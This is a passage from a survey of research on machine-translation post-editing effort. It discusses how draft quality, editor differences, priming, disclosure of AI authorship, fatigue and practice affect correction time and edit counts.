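| M01 (lowest BLEU) | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| No draft | – | 0.23 | 6.00 |
| M10 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 6.45 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 |
| M06 | 35.7 | 0.77 | 8.25 |

Translators worked more slowly with drafts from six of the 13 systems than with no draft, although the difference for Microsoft's system was only 0.02 seconds. Correction time rose by 0.044 seconds per BLEU point across all 13 systems but fell by 0.514 seconds per point among the eight best. Zouhar and colleagues warn against taking either number literally and conclude that the link between quality and time is weak. The positive slope depends on one system, M01. If we refit the line to the published averages without it, the slope becomes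 slightly negative, at −0.02.

These results contradict the Spanish ones less than they seem to. M10 is M08 with about 3 percent more training, and the two models' drafts needed the same amount of change. Yet M10's drafts took 57 percent longer to correct. It is hard to see how the drafts themselves could have caused that. Three quarters of the extra time came before the editor's first change to a segment, when most of the obvious interruptions also occurred.

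Chance differences in which editors corrected each system's drafts probably contributed too. Only one person corrected each system's version of each document, so a system's average depends on eight of the 15 editors. If the Czech editors varied in speed as much as the Spanish ones, this alone would typically shift a system's average by about a third of a second, as much as a difference of two BLEU points would at 0.16 seconds per point. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that draft quality has no effect on time. It better supports the conclusion that 15 editors are too few to detect a small improvement.

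#### The cap on thinking time

The translation software recorded how long each editor spent in a segment before making the first change, which Zouhar and colleagues call think time. The highest total for any segment was 1,482 seconds per word, which must include a break. To limit the damage, they capped think time:

> estimated time per word = time per word after the first change + the smaller of think time per word and 10 seconds

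This cap shortens the time recorded for a slow sentence, whereas Translated's 10-second limit removes the sentence altogether. The cap is generous, since think time averaged only 1.09 seconds per word. For a 25-word segment, about the average length, it allows 250 seconds. If an editor takes a five-minute phone call before the first change, the cap removes only about 50 of the 300 seconds. The rest adds 10 seconds per word to that segment and about 0.1 seconds per word to the system's average over 99 segments. Three such calls would cancel the saving expected from two extra BLEU points, based on the Spanish results.

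The cap doesn't limit breaks taken after the first change. It also allows only 30 seconds for a three-word heading, so it could cut off time spent on genuine research. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of filter significantly affected the results and that theirs may not be the best. A stricter cap might well have changed both slopes.

### A human translation also takes work

The human translation was the closest to a perfect draft in the experiment. It looked the same on screen as the machine drafts, and the instructions said any draft might be human or automatic. The editors still changed it and spent 3.17 seconds per word on it, more than half the time they needed to translate from scratch.

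Some of those changes were probably necessary, since reviewers gave the unedited human translation an average error score of 0.59 per sentence, slightly worse than the overall average of 0.51. Others may have been matters of taste. Correction effort stayed well above zero even though a professional had considered the draft finished.

The reviewers took 5.31 seconds per word on this unedited human translation, longer than on any other version they received, even though they were told to fix only true errors. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the translation needed more thorough checking because nobody had edited it first, and that the reviewers may not have expected such a text. So two groups of professionals, with different instructions and expectations, spent very different amounts of time on the same translation.

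Translated's target for a flawless draft is one second per word, but the reviewers still took between 2.12 and 4.83 seconds per word on texts that a professional had already post-edited. Dell's records suggest that one second may be realistic for a sentence that someone reads and confirms, but the average over a whole text will stay higher as long as people find things to change.

### Separating the system, the editor and the text

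A crossed design balances differences between editors and texts so that they roughly cancel out. A mixed-effects model goes further and estimates them together with the effect of the system. For the time t that one editor spends on one sentence from one system, it can take this form:

> ln(t) = μ + β(system) + γ × length + u(editor) + v(sentence) + w(editor, system) + e

| Term | What it absorbs |
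|---|---|
| μ | The typical time in the comparison condition, such as translating without a draft |
| β(system) | The change in time that this system brings for a typical editor and sentence |
| γ × length | The extra time that longer sentences take |
| u(editor) | This editor's usual speed and thoroughness |
| v(sentence) | The difficulty of this sentence, whichever system drafted it |
| w(editor, system) | How much more or less this editor gains from this system than other editors do |
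| e | Everything else, such as a telephone call or an unusually bad draft of this sentence |

The model is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random terms. The researcher wants to know β and γ, so the model estimates them as fixed numbers. It treats u, v and w as random draws that average zero, and estimates how widely they vary. The editors and sentences then count as samples from a larger population, so the results can apply to people and texts outside the experiment.

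Taking the logarithm keeps a few very long times from dominating the results and lets readers convert the effects to percentages. If β is −0.49, the time is multiplied by e to the power −0.49, which is about 0.61, so the system saves about 39 percent of the time.

#### Six languages

That −0.49 comes from Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022). *DivEMT* had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, with three translators per language. For each document in each language, one translator worked from scratch, another corrected Google Translate's draft, and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, a weaker open-source system. The statistical model used 7,434 timings of 413 sentences.

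Google's drafts reduced translation time for Ukrainian by an estimated 39 percent, and mBART-50's reduced it by 20 percent. For Italian, the statistical model adds −0.40 to Google's effect, for a total of −0.89, or a saving of 59 percent. For Vietnamese, it adds 0.13, which reduces the saving to 30 percent. The table converts the published median speeds into seconds per word and divides Google's advantage over mBART-50 by the difference in their BLEU scores.

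| Language | From scratch | mBART-50 draft | Google draft | Google's lead in BLEU | Seconds saved per BLEU point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 17.1 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 0.10 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 0.03 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 0.08 |

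The better system's output was faster to correct in all six languages. This helps reconcile the Spanish and Czech results, because a large gap in quality shows clearly in correction time, while differences between people obscure a gap of one or two BLEU points. The time saved per BLEU point was smaller than in the Spanish experiment in every language and varied more than fourfold across languages, so a BLEU point does not correspond to a fixed number of seconds saved.

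BLEU is even less useful for comparing languages. Among the six languages, Google's output scored highest in Vietnamese, at 45.1, and lowest in Dutch, at 29.1, but the speed-up over translating from scratch was smallest in Vietnamese and largest in Dutch.

The share of Google's sentences that translators left untouched also varied by language, from about 25 percent in Dutch and Italian to 3 percent in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. A company that excludes untouched sentences, as Translated does, would therefore ignore much more of the system's success in some languages than in others.

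Each language had only three translators, so some of the differences between languages are probably differences between translators. Even without a draft, the translators into Turkish needed less than half as long as those into Ukrainian, and the researchers could not explain this by the properties of the languages. Their final model lets the benefit of a draft vary from sentence to sentence but leaves out the w term for editors.

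#### How much depends on the editor

Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, show why that term matters. They compared post-editing with translation from scratch, using a model that let the effect of having a draft vary by translator. Of the nine translators they analysed, one was 7 percent slower with a draft and another was about five times as fast. They had already excluded a tenth, who accepted 68 percent of the drafts unchanged. In a group of three, one translator from either end of that range could decide the result for a whole language.

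*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the editor and the text affect editing time when the system stays the same. In the experiment, 24 professionals corrected drafts from one system, with or without the likely errors highlighted. A statistical model explained 93 percent of the variation in editing time when it included the individual translators and segments, and 41 percent when it didn't. The 41 percent includes the effect of segment length.

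Editors also differ in what they turn the same draft into, even when they have the same instructions. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked two groups to make French machine translations of research abstracts fit for a French-language journal. One group consisted of translators and linguists, and the other of language-technology researchers, who were encouraged to edit the abstracts of their own papers. The 24 drafts that both groups edited averaged 175 words. The edited versions averaged 177 words for the translators and linguists and 196 for the researchers.

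A mixed-effects model could also improve the analysis of company records if the same translators work with several systems. The u term would then account for changes in who does the work. The v term would help much less, because a client normally pays for a sentence to be translated only once. If only one system drafts a sentence, the model can't separate the ease of the sentence from the quality of the draft.

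### Which errors take time

Drafts from two systems can contain the same number of errors but take different amounts of time to correct. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, Daems and colleagues (2017) had 13 professionals and 10 students correct Google's draft Dutch translations of eight English newspaper texts while an eye tracker and a keystroke logger recorded their work. Two of the researchers had already marked every error in the drafts and weighted each from 0 to 4 by seriousness.

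Drafts with more serious errors took longer to correct, attracted more eye fixations and had a higher HTER. But the errors that raised HTER were mostly different from those that raised correction time. Time rose mainly with problems of coherence, such as statements that don't make sense together, while HTER rose with grammatical agreement errors, spelling mistakes and shifts in meaning. Agreement and spelling errors were linked only to HTER, but shifts in meaning also affected people's eye movements.

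A new system could therefore fix most agreement and spelling errors, and lower HTER, without saving much time. This may partly explain why correction has not always become faster with the move from statistical to neural translation, even though drafts became much more fluent. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) tested the two kinds of draft on 25 professionals and 27 students working from English into Spanish, and found no significant difference in post-editing time.

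The link between particular errors and effort is less certain than the Dutch experiment's 721 timings suggest, because they come from only 63 sentences. Each sentence had a single draft, so an error always appeared together with whatever else made its sentence difficult. The researchers also let their software pick the significant error types from a longer list, which makes chance findings more likely. A stronger test would plant different errors in the same sentence and give each version to different editors.

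In an earlier study, *Relations between different types of post-editing operations, cognitive effort and temporal effort*, Popović, Lommel and colleagues (2014) found that another type of error, wrongly chosen words, took the most time to correct in statistical drafts. However, they had only the total time for each sentence and divided it equally among the edits. If a 30-second correction involved two wrong words and one misplaced word, each edit counted as 10 seconds, even if moving the misplaced word had taken 20. They also found that time rose almost in proportion to sentence length, which is why the model above has a separate term for length.

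### Large language models

Experiments with large language models have also found clear gains with puzzling exceptions. In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four literary translators worked on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, from English into Italian. Each translated one passage from scratch and corrected drafts of three others, produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model that the researchers had trained further on fiction.

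| Draft | Total time in minutes | Edits per hundred words (HTER) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 | 54 |
| Mistral | 87 | 71 |
| None | 116 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 52 |

GPT-3.5's drafts needed the fewest edits but took the longest to edit. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that its errors were harder to fix, which would fit the Dutch findings. But each total covers only four passages, one per translator, so a single slow session could have changed the order. The translators could also read the text before the clock started, so the times omit some of their thinking.

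Zhong, Wang and Tian compared generative AI such as ChatGPT with conventional neural translation in an experiment with 30 post-editors working from Chinese into English. Drafts from generative AI took less time and effort to correct and led to better final texts, but omissions were a marked problem. Correction time doesn't reflect omissions that the editor overlooks.

The largest experiment is Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali randomly assigned each of 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI, and had them translate five short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Translators with a model took an average of 414 seconds per text, compared with 601 for those without.

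Merali compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by 12.3 percent and raised the grade that professional translators gave the result by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, so the time saved didn't come from accepting worse translations. This result and the random assignment make the experiment the strongest evidence here that better systems reduce the time people need. Merali's 2025 follow-up, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied the same approach to consultants, data analysts and managers, whose task time fell by 8 percent for each year of model progress.

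The exact size of the effect in translation is less certain. Analysing the logarithm of time, as the mixed-effects model above does, gives a saving of about 9 percent per tenfold increase in compute. Merali's main regressions control for the language and the text but not the individual translator, although each translator contributed several timings, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one. The times also include more than correction, because participants were given access to a model instead of a finished draft and had to ask it for help themselves.

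The average also hides a large difference between translators. Before the main tasks, everyone translated a text without AI. A tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by 21.1 percent for those who had taken longer than the median on that text, and by 4.9 percent for the faster half, which is too small a reduction to distinguish from zero with this much data. Two companies that adopted the same series of models could therefore record very different declines in correction time, depending on how fast their translators were to begin with.

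## Experiments on priming, anchoring and beliefs about the author

Correction effort can fall even when the drafts are no better, because reading a draft may change what the editor is willing to accept. Suppose a translator starting from a blank page would write "The meeting is on Monday", but the machine's draft is "The meeting takes place on Monday". Keeping the draft saves some typing, and the reader loses nothing. Now suppose the draft is "The holding of the meeting occurs on Monday". The translator would never have written that, but it is grammatical and accurate. After a few hundred similar sentences, it may seem good enough to leave, which also saves effort but gives the reader a worse text.

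Priming makes a person more likely to use a wording they have seen. Anchoring means that a person's final answer tends to stay close to the starting point they were given. The two are hard to tell apart in post-editing, because both make the corrected text more like the draft than an independent translation would be. Measuring that similarity is easier than finding out whether editors keep the machine's wording because it is good or only because it is already there.

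### Forty-eight translators, with and without drafts

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) tested both the likeness and its effect on quality. The researchers hired 16 freelance translators each for Arabic, French and German. Every translator worked on the same 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, on subjects such as schizophrenia and the 1896 Olympics, translating some from scratch and correcting Google Translate's drafts of the others. The researchers randomly assigned the sentences to the two conditions and varied which condition came first, which the 2012 field test by Federico and colleagues had not done.

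To test for priming, the researchers calculated the edit distance between Google's draft and every finished translation, including those by people who had never seen the draft. The unaided translations provide a baseline, since any two translations of a sentence share some wording. The researchers then compared the average distance for each sentence across conditions. The post-edited versions were closer to the draft in all three languages (p < 0.001 for each). The published test statistics show that the difference was very consistent across the 27 sentences, but they don't give its size in edits.

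In one French example of this closeness, Google had translated "train of thought" with the word for a railway train. The post-editor used the proper idiom instead, "fil de la pensée" (thread of thought), and made the start of the sentence plural, but kept the rest of the draft's structure.

Crowd workers also ranked the post-edited translations higher in all three languages, although the evidence was weaker for German (p < 0.05) than for Arabic and French (p < 0.001). Three workers judged every pair of translations of the same sentence, with the English original and a reference translation in view. Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages, though six of the 16 German translators were faster without a draft.

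This result is the strongest evidence against the view that priming only does harm. If translators had lowered their standards to match the draft, the post-edited versions should have ranked below the unaided ones. Presumably the draft often supplied a phrase at least as good as the one the translator would have thought of, so keeping it was the right decision.

However, the raters were not professional translators, and they judged single sentences, so repetitive wording or a stiff style that becomes tiresome over several pages would not have affected the ranking. Closeness to the draft also does not prove that anyone's judgment changed, because a translator who deliberately keeps every usable phrase to save time would produce a similarly close text.

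### Traces of the draft in the finished text

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for traces of the machine in three existing datasets of news and subtitles, covering five translation directions. Each contained human translations, post-edited translations and raw machine output for the same texts. He used four measures:

> word variety = number of different words ÷ number of words
>
> lexical density = number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs ÷ number of words
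>
> length difference = difference in length between source and translation, ignoring its sign ÷ length of source
>
> word-order score = perplexity under a source-language model − perplexity under a target-language model

To compute the word-order score, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the old house" became determiner, adjective, noun. He trained one model on such sequences from news in the source language and another on sequences from news in the target language. The score compares the two models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A translation that follows the source language's word order gets a low score because the source-language model predicts it well and the target-language model predicts it badly.

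English to German occurs in two datasets, so there were six comparisons. The table gives the range across them, relative to human translation.

| Measure | Post-edited text | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Word variety | 1.2% to 4.8% lower | 2.9% to 10.9% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5% to 4.3% lower | 0.7% to 5.1% lower |
| Length difference | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1% to 38.5% lower |
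| Word-order score | 2.0% to 13.8% lower | 3.1% to 33.7% lower |

Word variety gives the clearest evidence. In all six comparisons, the variety of post-edited text fell between that of human translation and machine output, as expected if editors partly undo the machine's patterns of word choice. In the five comparisons where the machine output came from the same systems as the drafts, editors closed 30 to 81 percent of the gap.

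Length did not follow the expected pattern in subtitles. Post-edited German subtitles were not significantly closer in length to the source than human translations were, and post-edited French ones were further from it. Toral suggests the human translators, who were volunteers and perhaps not professionals, may have translated more literally than professionals would. In one of the news datasets, the source texts were themselves translations from Czech, and the human translators had worked from the Czech. Some of the difference between their translations and the post-edited ones therefore comes from the different source texts. This dataset also produced the largest differences in length and word order.

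Toral also cites two comparisons in which post-edited versions of a text varied less in wording or sentence structure than translations from scratch. In *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (2022), Volkart and Bouillon found that post-edited texts from real English-to-French jobs had a poorer vocabulary and less varied solutions. Their *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity* (2024) again found lower lexical diversity in three professional datasets. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) cites a finding by Castilho and Resende that the style of post-edited literary translations was closer to machine output than to human translation. It also notes that researchers know less about the effects of post-editing drafts from large language models.

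#### Where the traces did not show

In *Translationese and Post-editese*, Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) found no evidence that readers could tell post-edited texts from human translations. They used 87 of each from the Dutch newspaper experiment with 13 professionals and 10 students, and the two sets did not differ significantly in quality. The researchers showed pairs of the best texts to 174 people, many of them translation students, and asked which ones were post-edited. The readers labelled 697 of 1,392 texts correctly, almost exactly the half expected from guessing.

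A computer program trained to tell the two kinds of text apart did no better. It used 55 features of each text, including word variety, sentence length and the use of connectives. With the most useful combination of features, it reached 68 percent accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. But it got only seven right out of 16 texts that the researchers had set aside, apparently because it had learned peculiarities of the training texts.

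These results are compatible with Toral's. A difference of a few percent in word variety can be real on average over hundreds of sentences but far too small to identify a single article of about 150 words. The Dutch editors had also made about 52 edits per hundred words on average, so less of the draft remained to be detected. The test shows that traces of the machine draft don't necessarily bother readers.

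#### Choice, instruction or lower standards?

Editors also stay close to the draft because clients ask them to. The post-editors had done only light editing in both the subtitles and the news dataset with the Czech originals. Even instructions for full post-editing can require closeness. Those in *LangMark* (2025), a multilingual collection of corrected machine translations, require the right tone and style but also "using as much of the MT output as possible". Instructions probably don't explain everything, since the largest drop in word variety, 4.8 percent, came from the one dataset with full post-editing.

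Toral's analysis assumes that a more varied translation is better, but he acknowledges that technical texts need consistent wording. A 2009 study he summarizes found that reviewers of a translated software manual rated post-edited sentences higher for accuracy and human translations higher for style. When they had to choose a favourite, they chose the human translation 63 percent of the time. A company that checks only for errors could therefore conclude that post-editing had maintained quality, even though readers would have preferred a human translation.

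A weak draft seems to lower the quality of the final text more for some editors than for others. In the French experiment by Minder and colleagues, the eTranslation system produced poor drafts. The versions corrected by translators and linguists also received fairly low scores, but the versions corrected by language-technology researchers did not seem to be worse for it. Those researchers knew the subject, which probably made them less dependent on the draft. DeepL produced the best drafts, but the final texts based on them were rated slightly lower than those based on Systran's.

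### Telling editors who wrote the draft

Nobody told the translators in the experiment by Green and colleagues that the drafts came from Google, and one translator praised them as "far better than the ones of Google". If a system's reputation affects how people edit, correction effort could change even if the drafts stayed the same.

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with scientific writing in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers from 2024, based on passages extracted from each paper. They recruited 297 people with relevant degrees as authors. Each author edited three abstracts to make them good enough for an imaginary conference, with the extracted passages for reference. Authors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random. The 159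 reviewers judged 891 edited abstracts without knowing where they came from.

The researchers randomly assigned authors to one of four groups. Each group edited either the published human abstracts or the AI ones, and either knew the origin or did not. The researchers then counted the characters that differed between each abstract before and after editing.

| | Origin not disclosed | Origin disclosed | Effect of disclosure |
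|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstract | 310 characters | 248 characters | −62 (p = 0.045) |
| AI abstract | 245 characters | 211 characters | −35 (p = 0.176) |
| Human minus AI | 65 (p = 0.029) | 37 (p = 0.138) | −28 |

The left column reflects differences in the texts, not beliefs about who wrote them, because participants had no information about the abstracts' origin. They edited the AI abstracts less than the human ones, and one likely reason is that they found them easier to read. They rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68, and abstracts with higher ratings tended to be edited less. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognize the quirks of AI text, while others mistake fluency for quality.

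Hazra and colleagues tested the effect of beliefs about the author by telling some participants whether a human or an AI had written the abstract they were editing. Participants who knew that a human had written it changed 20 percent fewer characters than those who weren't told, possibly out of deference to the experts who wrote it. For AI abstracts, the drop was 14 percent and could easily be chance. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that disclosure led to more editing of AI abstracts, but their averages show less.

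They also say that disclosure made the amounts of editing converge. The gap shrank from 65 characters to 37, but this is weak evidence because individual authors differed so much, with standard deviations between 228 and 353 characters. Those figures give the 28-character shrinkage a standard error of about 40, so disclosure may not have narrowed the gap at all. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation, like the p-values for disclosure in the table, treats three abstracts by the same author as independent. The trial also measured how much text people changed, not how long they took.

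Lighter editing did not reduce acceptance. Reviewers accepted 73 percent of the edited human abstracts when the editors didn't know their origin and 74 percent when they did. For AI abstracts, the rates were 71 and 77 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that measured only the amount of editing would have recorded a 20 percent improvement in the human abstracts when all it had done was tell the editors whether a human or an AI had written them.

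#### What the keystrokes add

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial. They used 869 of the 891 keystroke logs, leaving out 22 in which the author seemed to have used AI. They divided the typing into bursts, starting a new one whenever the author paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. A clustering program then sorted the bursts into types, which the researchers grouped into four families: adding, deleting, substituting and restructuring.

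Among authors with at least a master's degree, knowing that an abstract came from AI reduced the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. Knowing that a human had written it had the opposite effect, with 11 points more restructuring and 18 points less substitution. Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as a stigma against AI text that leads people to patch it instead of reworking it. Replacing a phrase is probably quicker than reorganizing a sentence, so disclosing who wrote the abstract might affect correction time even when the number of changed characters stays the same.

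The reanalysis also found that edited text kept features of its draft when no translation was involved. The researchers scored every abstract on five aspects of style. Before editing, the AI abstracts made it clearer who did what and had better-built sentences, while the human abstracts were more coherent as a whole. All three differences remained after an average of about 300 edits per abstract.

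### When translators are wrong about the source

Hazra and colleagues never gave authors false information, so their trial can't show how people would edit an AI text that they believed a human had written. Daems and Macken did deceive participants in a 2020 experiment, which Li and Daems (2025) summarize in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* Daems and Macken asked professional translators either to revise a human translation or to post-edit a machine translation, from English into Dutch. Some of the revisers actually received machine output, and some of the post-editors received a human translation.

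The translators made the most changes to machine translations that they thought were human, and those changes also improved the text the most. So people may correct known machine output less partly because they aim lower. The way the task was described could also explain the difference, because translators who "post-edit" are used to instructions to keep what they can, while those who "revise" expect to polish a colleague's work. The deception changed both the task and the supposed author, so it is unclear which mattered.

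This seems to conflict with the results for abstracts, where people changed less when they knew a human was the author. But they also knew the text came from published experts, which might have discouraged changes, whereas translators routinely correct one another. We can't assume that a human label always raises or always lowers effort.

Li and Daems themselves studied 16 Chinese master's students, who corrected English translations of two four-sentence texts, one from the news and one literary. Each student received a human translation of one text and DeepL's translation of the other, without being told which was which, and had to guess. The researchers had matched the translations so that each contained eight errors with a combined severity of 14. They then scored each student's corrections:

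> revision quality = (severity of errors corrected − severity of errors introduced) ÷ severity of all errors in the draft

A score of 1 means that the student fixed every error and introduced none. Students averaged only 0.30 on DeepL's literary translation and 0.01 on the human one, a significant difference. For news, they averaged 0.21 on DeepL's translation and 0.12 on the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the literary translations may have nothing to do with beliefs about the author, since DeepL's version contained twice as many accuracy errors, which may be easier to spot.

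Comparing the students by what they believed about the source gives little more than anecdotal evidence. The one student out of eight who thought DeepL's news translation was human scored 0.29, against 0.20 for those who recognized it as machine output. This matches the result of Daems and Macken, but it rests on a single student. For the human news translation, the four who recognized it scored 0.20 and the four who took it for machine output scored 0.04. Because the students formed their beliefs by reading the text, careful readers may have been better both at guessing the source and at finding errors. Randomly assigning labels to professionals is a much better test, so the 2020 experiment deserves more weight.

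### Edits that nobody needed

Priming lowers correction effort, but editors also raise it by changing passages that have no errors. Li and Daems asked two experienced translators to classify every change the students made. In all four versions, the students changed many passages without errors, even though their guidelines were to keep as much of the translation as possible. They made the most such changes to the human news translation. Li and Daems cite earlier research suggesting that translators find it hard to follow such guidelines when a draft conflicts with their own preferences.

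Some of these changes are improvements, others make no difference, and a few introduce errors. Li and Daems call a change that makes no difference a "hyperrevision" and one that introduces an error an "overrevision". Both take time that would wrongly count against the draft in a score. The Czech editors who spent over three seconds per word on a finished human translation probably made some such changes too.

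The human abstracts in the trial by Hazra and colleagues are another example. They had already appeared at leading conferences, yet authors who didn't know this changed 310 characters on average. People whose job is to edit, and who may earn a bonus for a convincing result, are unlikely to leave a text unchanged. The changes may have been useful, since more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to persuade the reviewers. Even so, heavy editing doesn't mean the draft was unfit to publish.

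Da Silva and colleagues found that edits raised the style scores of the weakest quarter of passages and lowered those of the strongest quarter, in all four families of edits. They conclude that people tend to damage the best writing. But part of this pattern would appear even if the edits were random. A passage with an exceptionally high score has little room to improve, so almost any change will move it toward the average, just as almost any change will help a passage with an exceptionally low score. Comparing each edit with a random change to the same passage would show how much of the damage comes from the editors' choices.

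### A single score and a trend

A simple equation shows how these effects combine:

> edits made = repairs the draft needs − needed repairs the editor lets pass + edits nobody needed

Priming, anchoring and beliefs about the author can each distort a single score. If a draft needs ten repairs, and the editor makes eight of them plus three unnecessary changes, the record has 11 edits. That is close to the right number only because the missed repairs and unnecessary changes nearly cancel out. Comparing systems doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If editors know which system wrote each draft, its reputation may influence how closely they check it, so experimenters should hide the source or assign labels at random.

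A trend is less vulnerable to a constant distortion, which affects every year in the same way. The trend becomes misleading when editors' habits change. In this invented example, the number of needed repairs halves in every version of year 2.

| | Repairs needed | Let pass | Unneeded edits | Edits made | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 11 | |
| Year 2, same habits | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 | −36% |
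| Year 2, editors let more pass | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −45% |
| Year 2, fewer unneeded edits | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −55% |
| Year 2, both changes | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −64% |

If the editors keep the same habits, the recorded decline is smaller than the real one, because they continue to make the three unnecessary edits. The recorded decline is larger than the real one when both changes in habits occur. The difference between 36 and 64 percent comes entirely from the changes in the editors' habits.

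Neural systems write more fluently than the statistical ones they replaced, which makes it easier for editors to accept an unidiomatic phrase or miss an error. Toral found some evidence of this in the subtitles. In German, word variety was 3.5 percent below human translation after people corrected statistical drafts, and 4.2 percent below after they corrected neural ones. In French, the figures were 0.7 and 1.9 percent. The neural drafts had needed fewer edits, so when a company switches to a neural system, part of the reduction in editing could come from editors leaving more of the machine's typical wording in the text. The differences are small, though, and fluent drafts also need less editing because there is less to fix.

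Editors' attitudes to AI may also affect how much they correct. In the trial by Hazra and colleagues, when authors knew that an abstract came from AI, those who were willing to write with AI did less editing, while disclosure made little difference to the others. This result is tentative because the researchers tested many of the participants' characteristics and only a few mattered. If it holds and more editors become comfortable with AI each year, they may correct the same drafts more lightly. An industry could produce the same decline in correction by telling its editors more firmly to leave matters of taste alone, which would save money without showing that the AI had improved.

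None of these experiments followed the same editors for several years, so the size of any such shift is unknown. A company could measure it by mixing a few drafts from an old system into each year's work, without revealing their source. Editors have become more tolerant if they leave more of those drafts unchanged each year, and faster if they make the same changes in less time.

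## Fatigue, practice and pay

An editor's speed can change even when the drafts stay the same. Vela and colleagues call editing time a subjective measure of effort because it depends on experience, working conditions and ability. Ability mostly explains why one translator is faster than another. Experience and working conditions change over time, so they can also alter a company's average from year to year.

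### Fatigue

Fatigue can lengthen or shorten correction time. One tired editor may read more slowly and reread sentences, which makes the draft look worse. Another may check less, which makes the draft look better. Suppose a company's editors take 3.0 seconds per word when they are fresh. If half of them slow to 3.4 by late afternoon and the other half speed up to 2.6 by skipping checks, the average is still 3.0, although more errors get through.

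Little direct evidence shows which effect is larger. Mao (2022), in *Differentiated Measurements for Fatigue and Demotivation in Translation Process*, observes that translation researchers all try to control for fatigue but hardly ever measure it. The Spanish experiment with nine systems, for example, presented the texts in random order, partly to dilute any effect of fatigue. This makes the comparison between systems fairer, but it doesn't show how much fatigue matters.

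The closest evidence comes from people translating from scratch. González (2026), in *Investigating differences between translation sessions and intervals using keystroke logging*, recorded 23 undergraduates at a Spanish university as they translated three texts of 814 to 965 words from English. They spent two one-hour sessions on each text, at least three hours apart. González divided each session into six intervals of about ten minutes. Typing speed held steady for the first five, but in the sixth it was about 18 characters a minute slower than in the first.

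Gradual tiredness should have slowed the students gradually. A sudden drop in the last ten minutes seems more consistent with students going back over a finished translation. González mentions this possibility along with fatigue, fading attention and relaxing as the end approaches, but the data can't separate these explanations.

Familiarity with a text had a clearer effect. In the second session the students typed about 8.5 characters a minute faster and made 25 percent fewer long pauses. They were slowest on a technical text about a medicine in the first session, but in the second they were about as fast on it as on the other two texts. This supports Kirchner's suggestion that people speed up as they work through a long document.

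Studies of other kinds of work give indirect evidence of how soon post-editors tire. Mao cites an eye-tracking study of computer work in which signs of fatigue appeared after 30 to 40 minutes and brief lapses into sleep after 40 to 50. In simple reaction-time tests, 20 minutes can be enough to tire people and worsen their performance. But these tests are more monotonous than post-editing, so editors may take longer to tire.

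Mao also summarizes a theory of how people respond when a task demands more effort than they had planned to give it. At first, they can often compensate by concentrating harder, so their performance looks normal although they are tired. Later, they may lower their goals and eventually stop trying. In post-editing, this theory implies that correction time could stay level for a while and then fall as the editor accepts lower quality. Boredom could produce the same pattern.

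An experimenter could test how fatigue affects editing by planting known errors throughout a three-hour job and giving each editor the segments in a different random order. If editors slowed down as the job went on but still fixed the same share of the errors, that would suggest they were reading more slowly. If they sped up and fixed fewer, that would suggest they were checking less.

### Practice

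Practice can reduce correction time within days. In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), 29 translation students spent eight sessions over five days correcting German machine translations of English patent titles and abstracts. About half the drafts came from a fixed neural system, and the rest from a version that learned from each correction as the student worked.

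The researchers used a mixed-effects model to separate the effect of the day from that of the system. Students took about 17 percent less time on the second day than on the first, and 29 percent less on the fifth. The system that learned reduced time by only 4 percent compared with the fixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but its drafts needed 14 percent fewer edits and 17 percent fewer keystrokes and clicks. A company timing the students that week would have seen a large improvement even with the fixed system. Some of the students' gain may have come from checking less carefully rather than from greater skill, which can't be determined from time alone.

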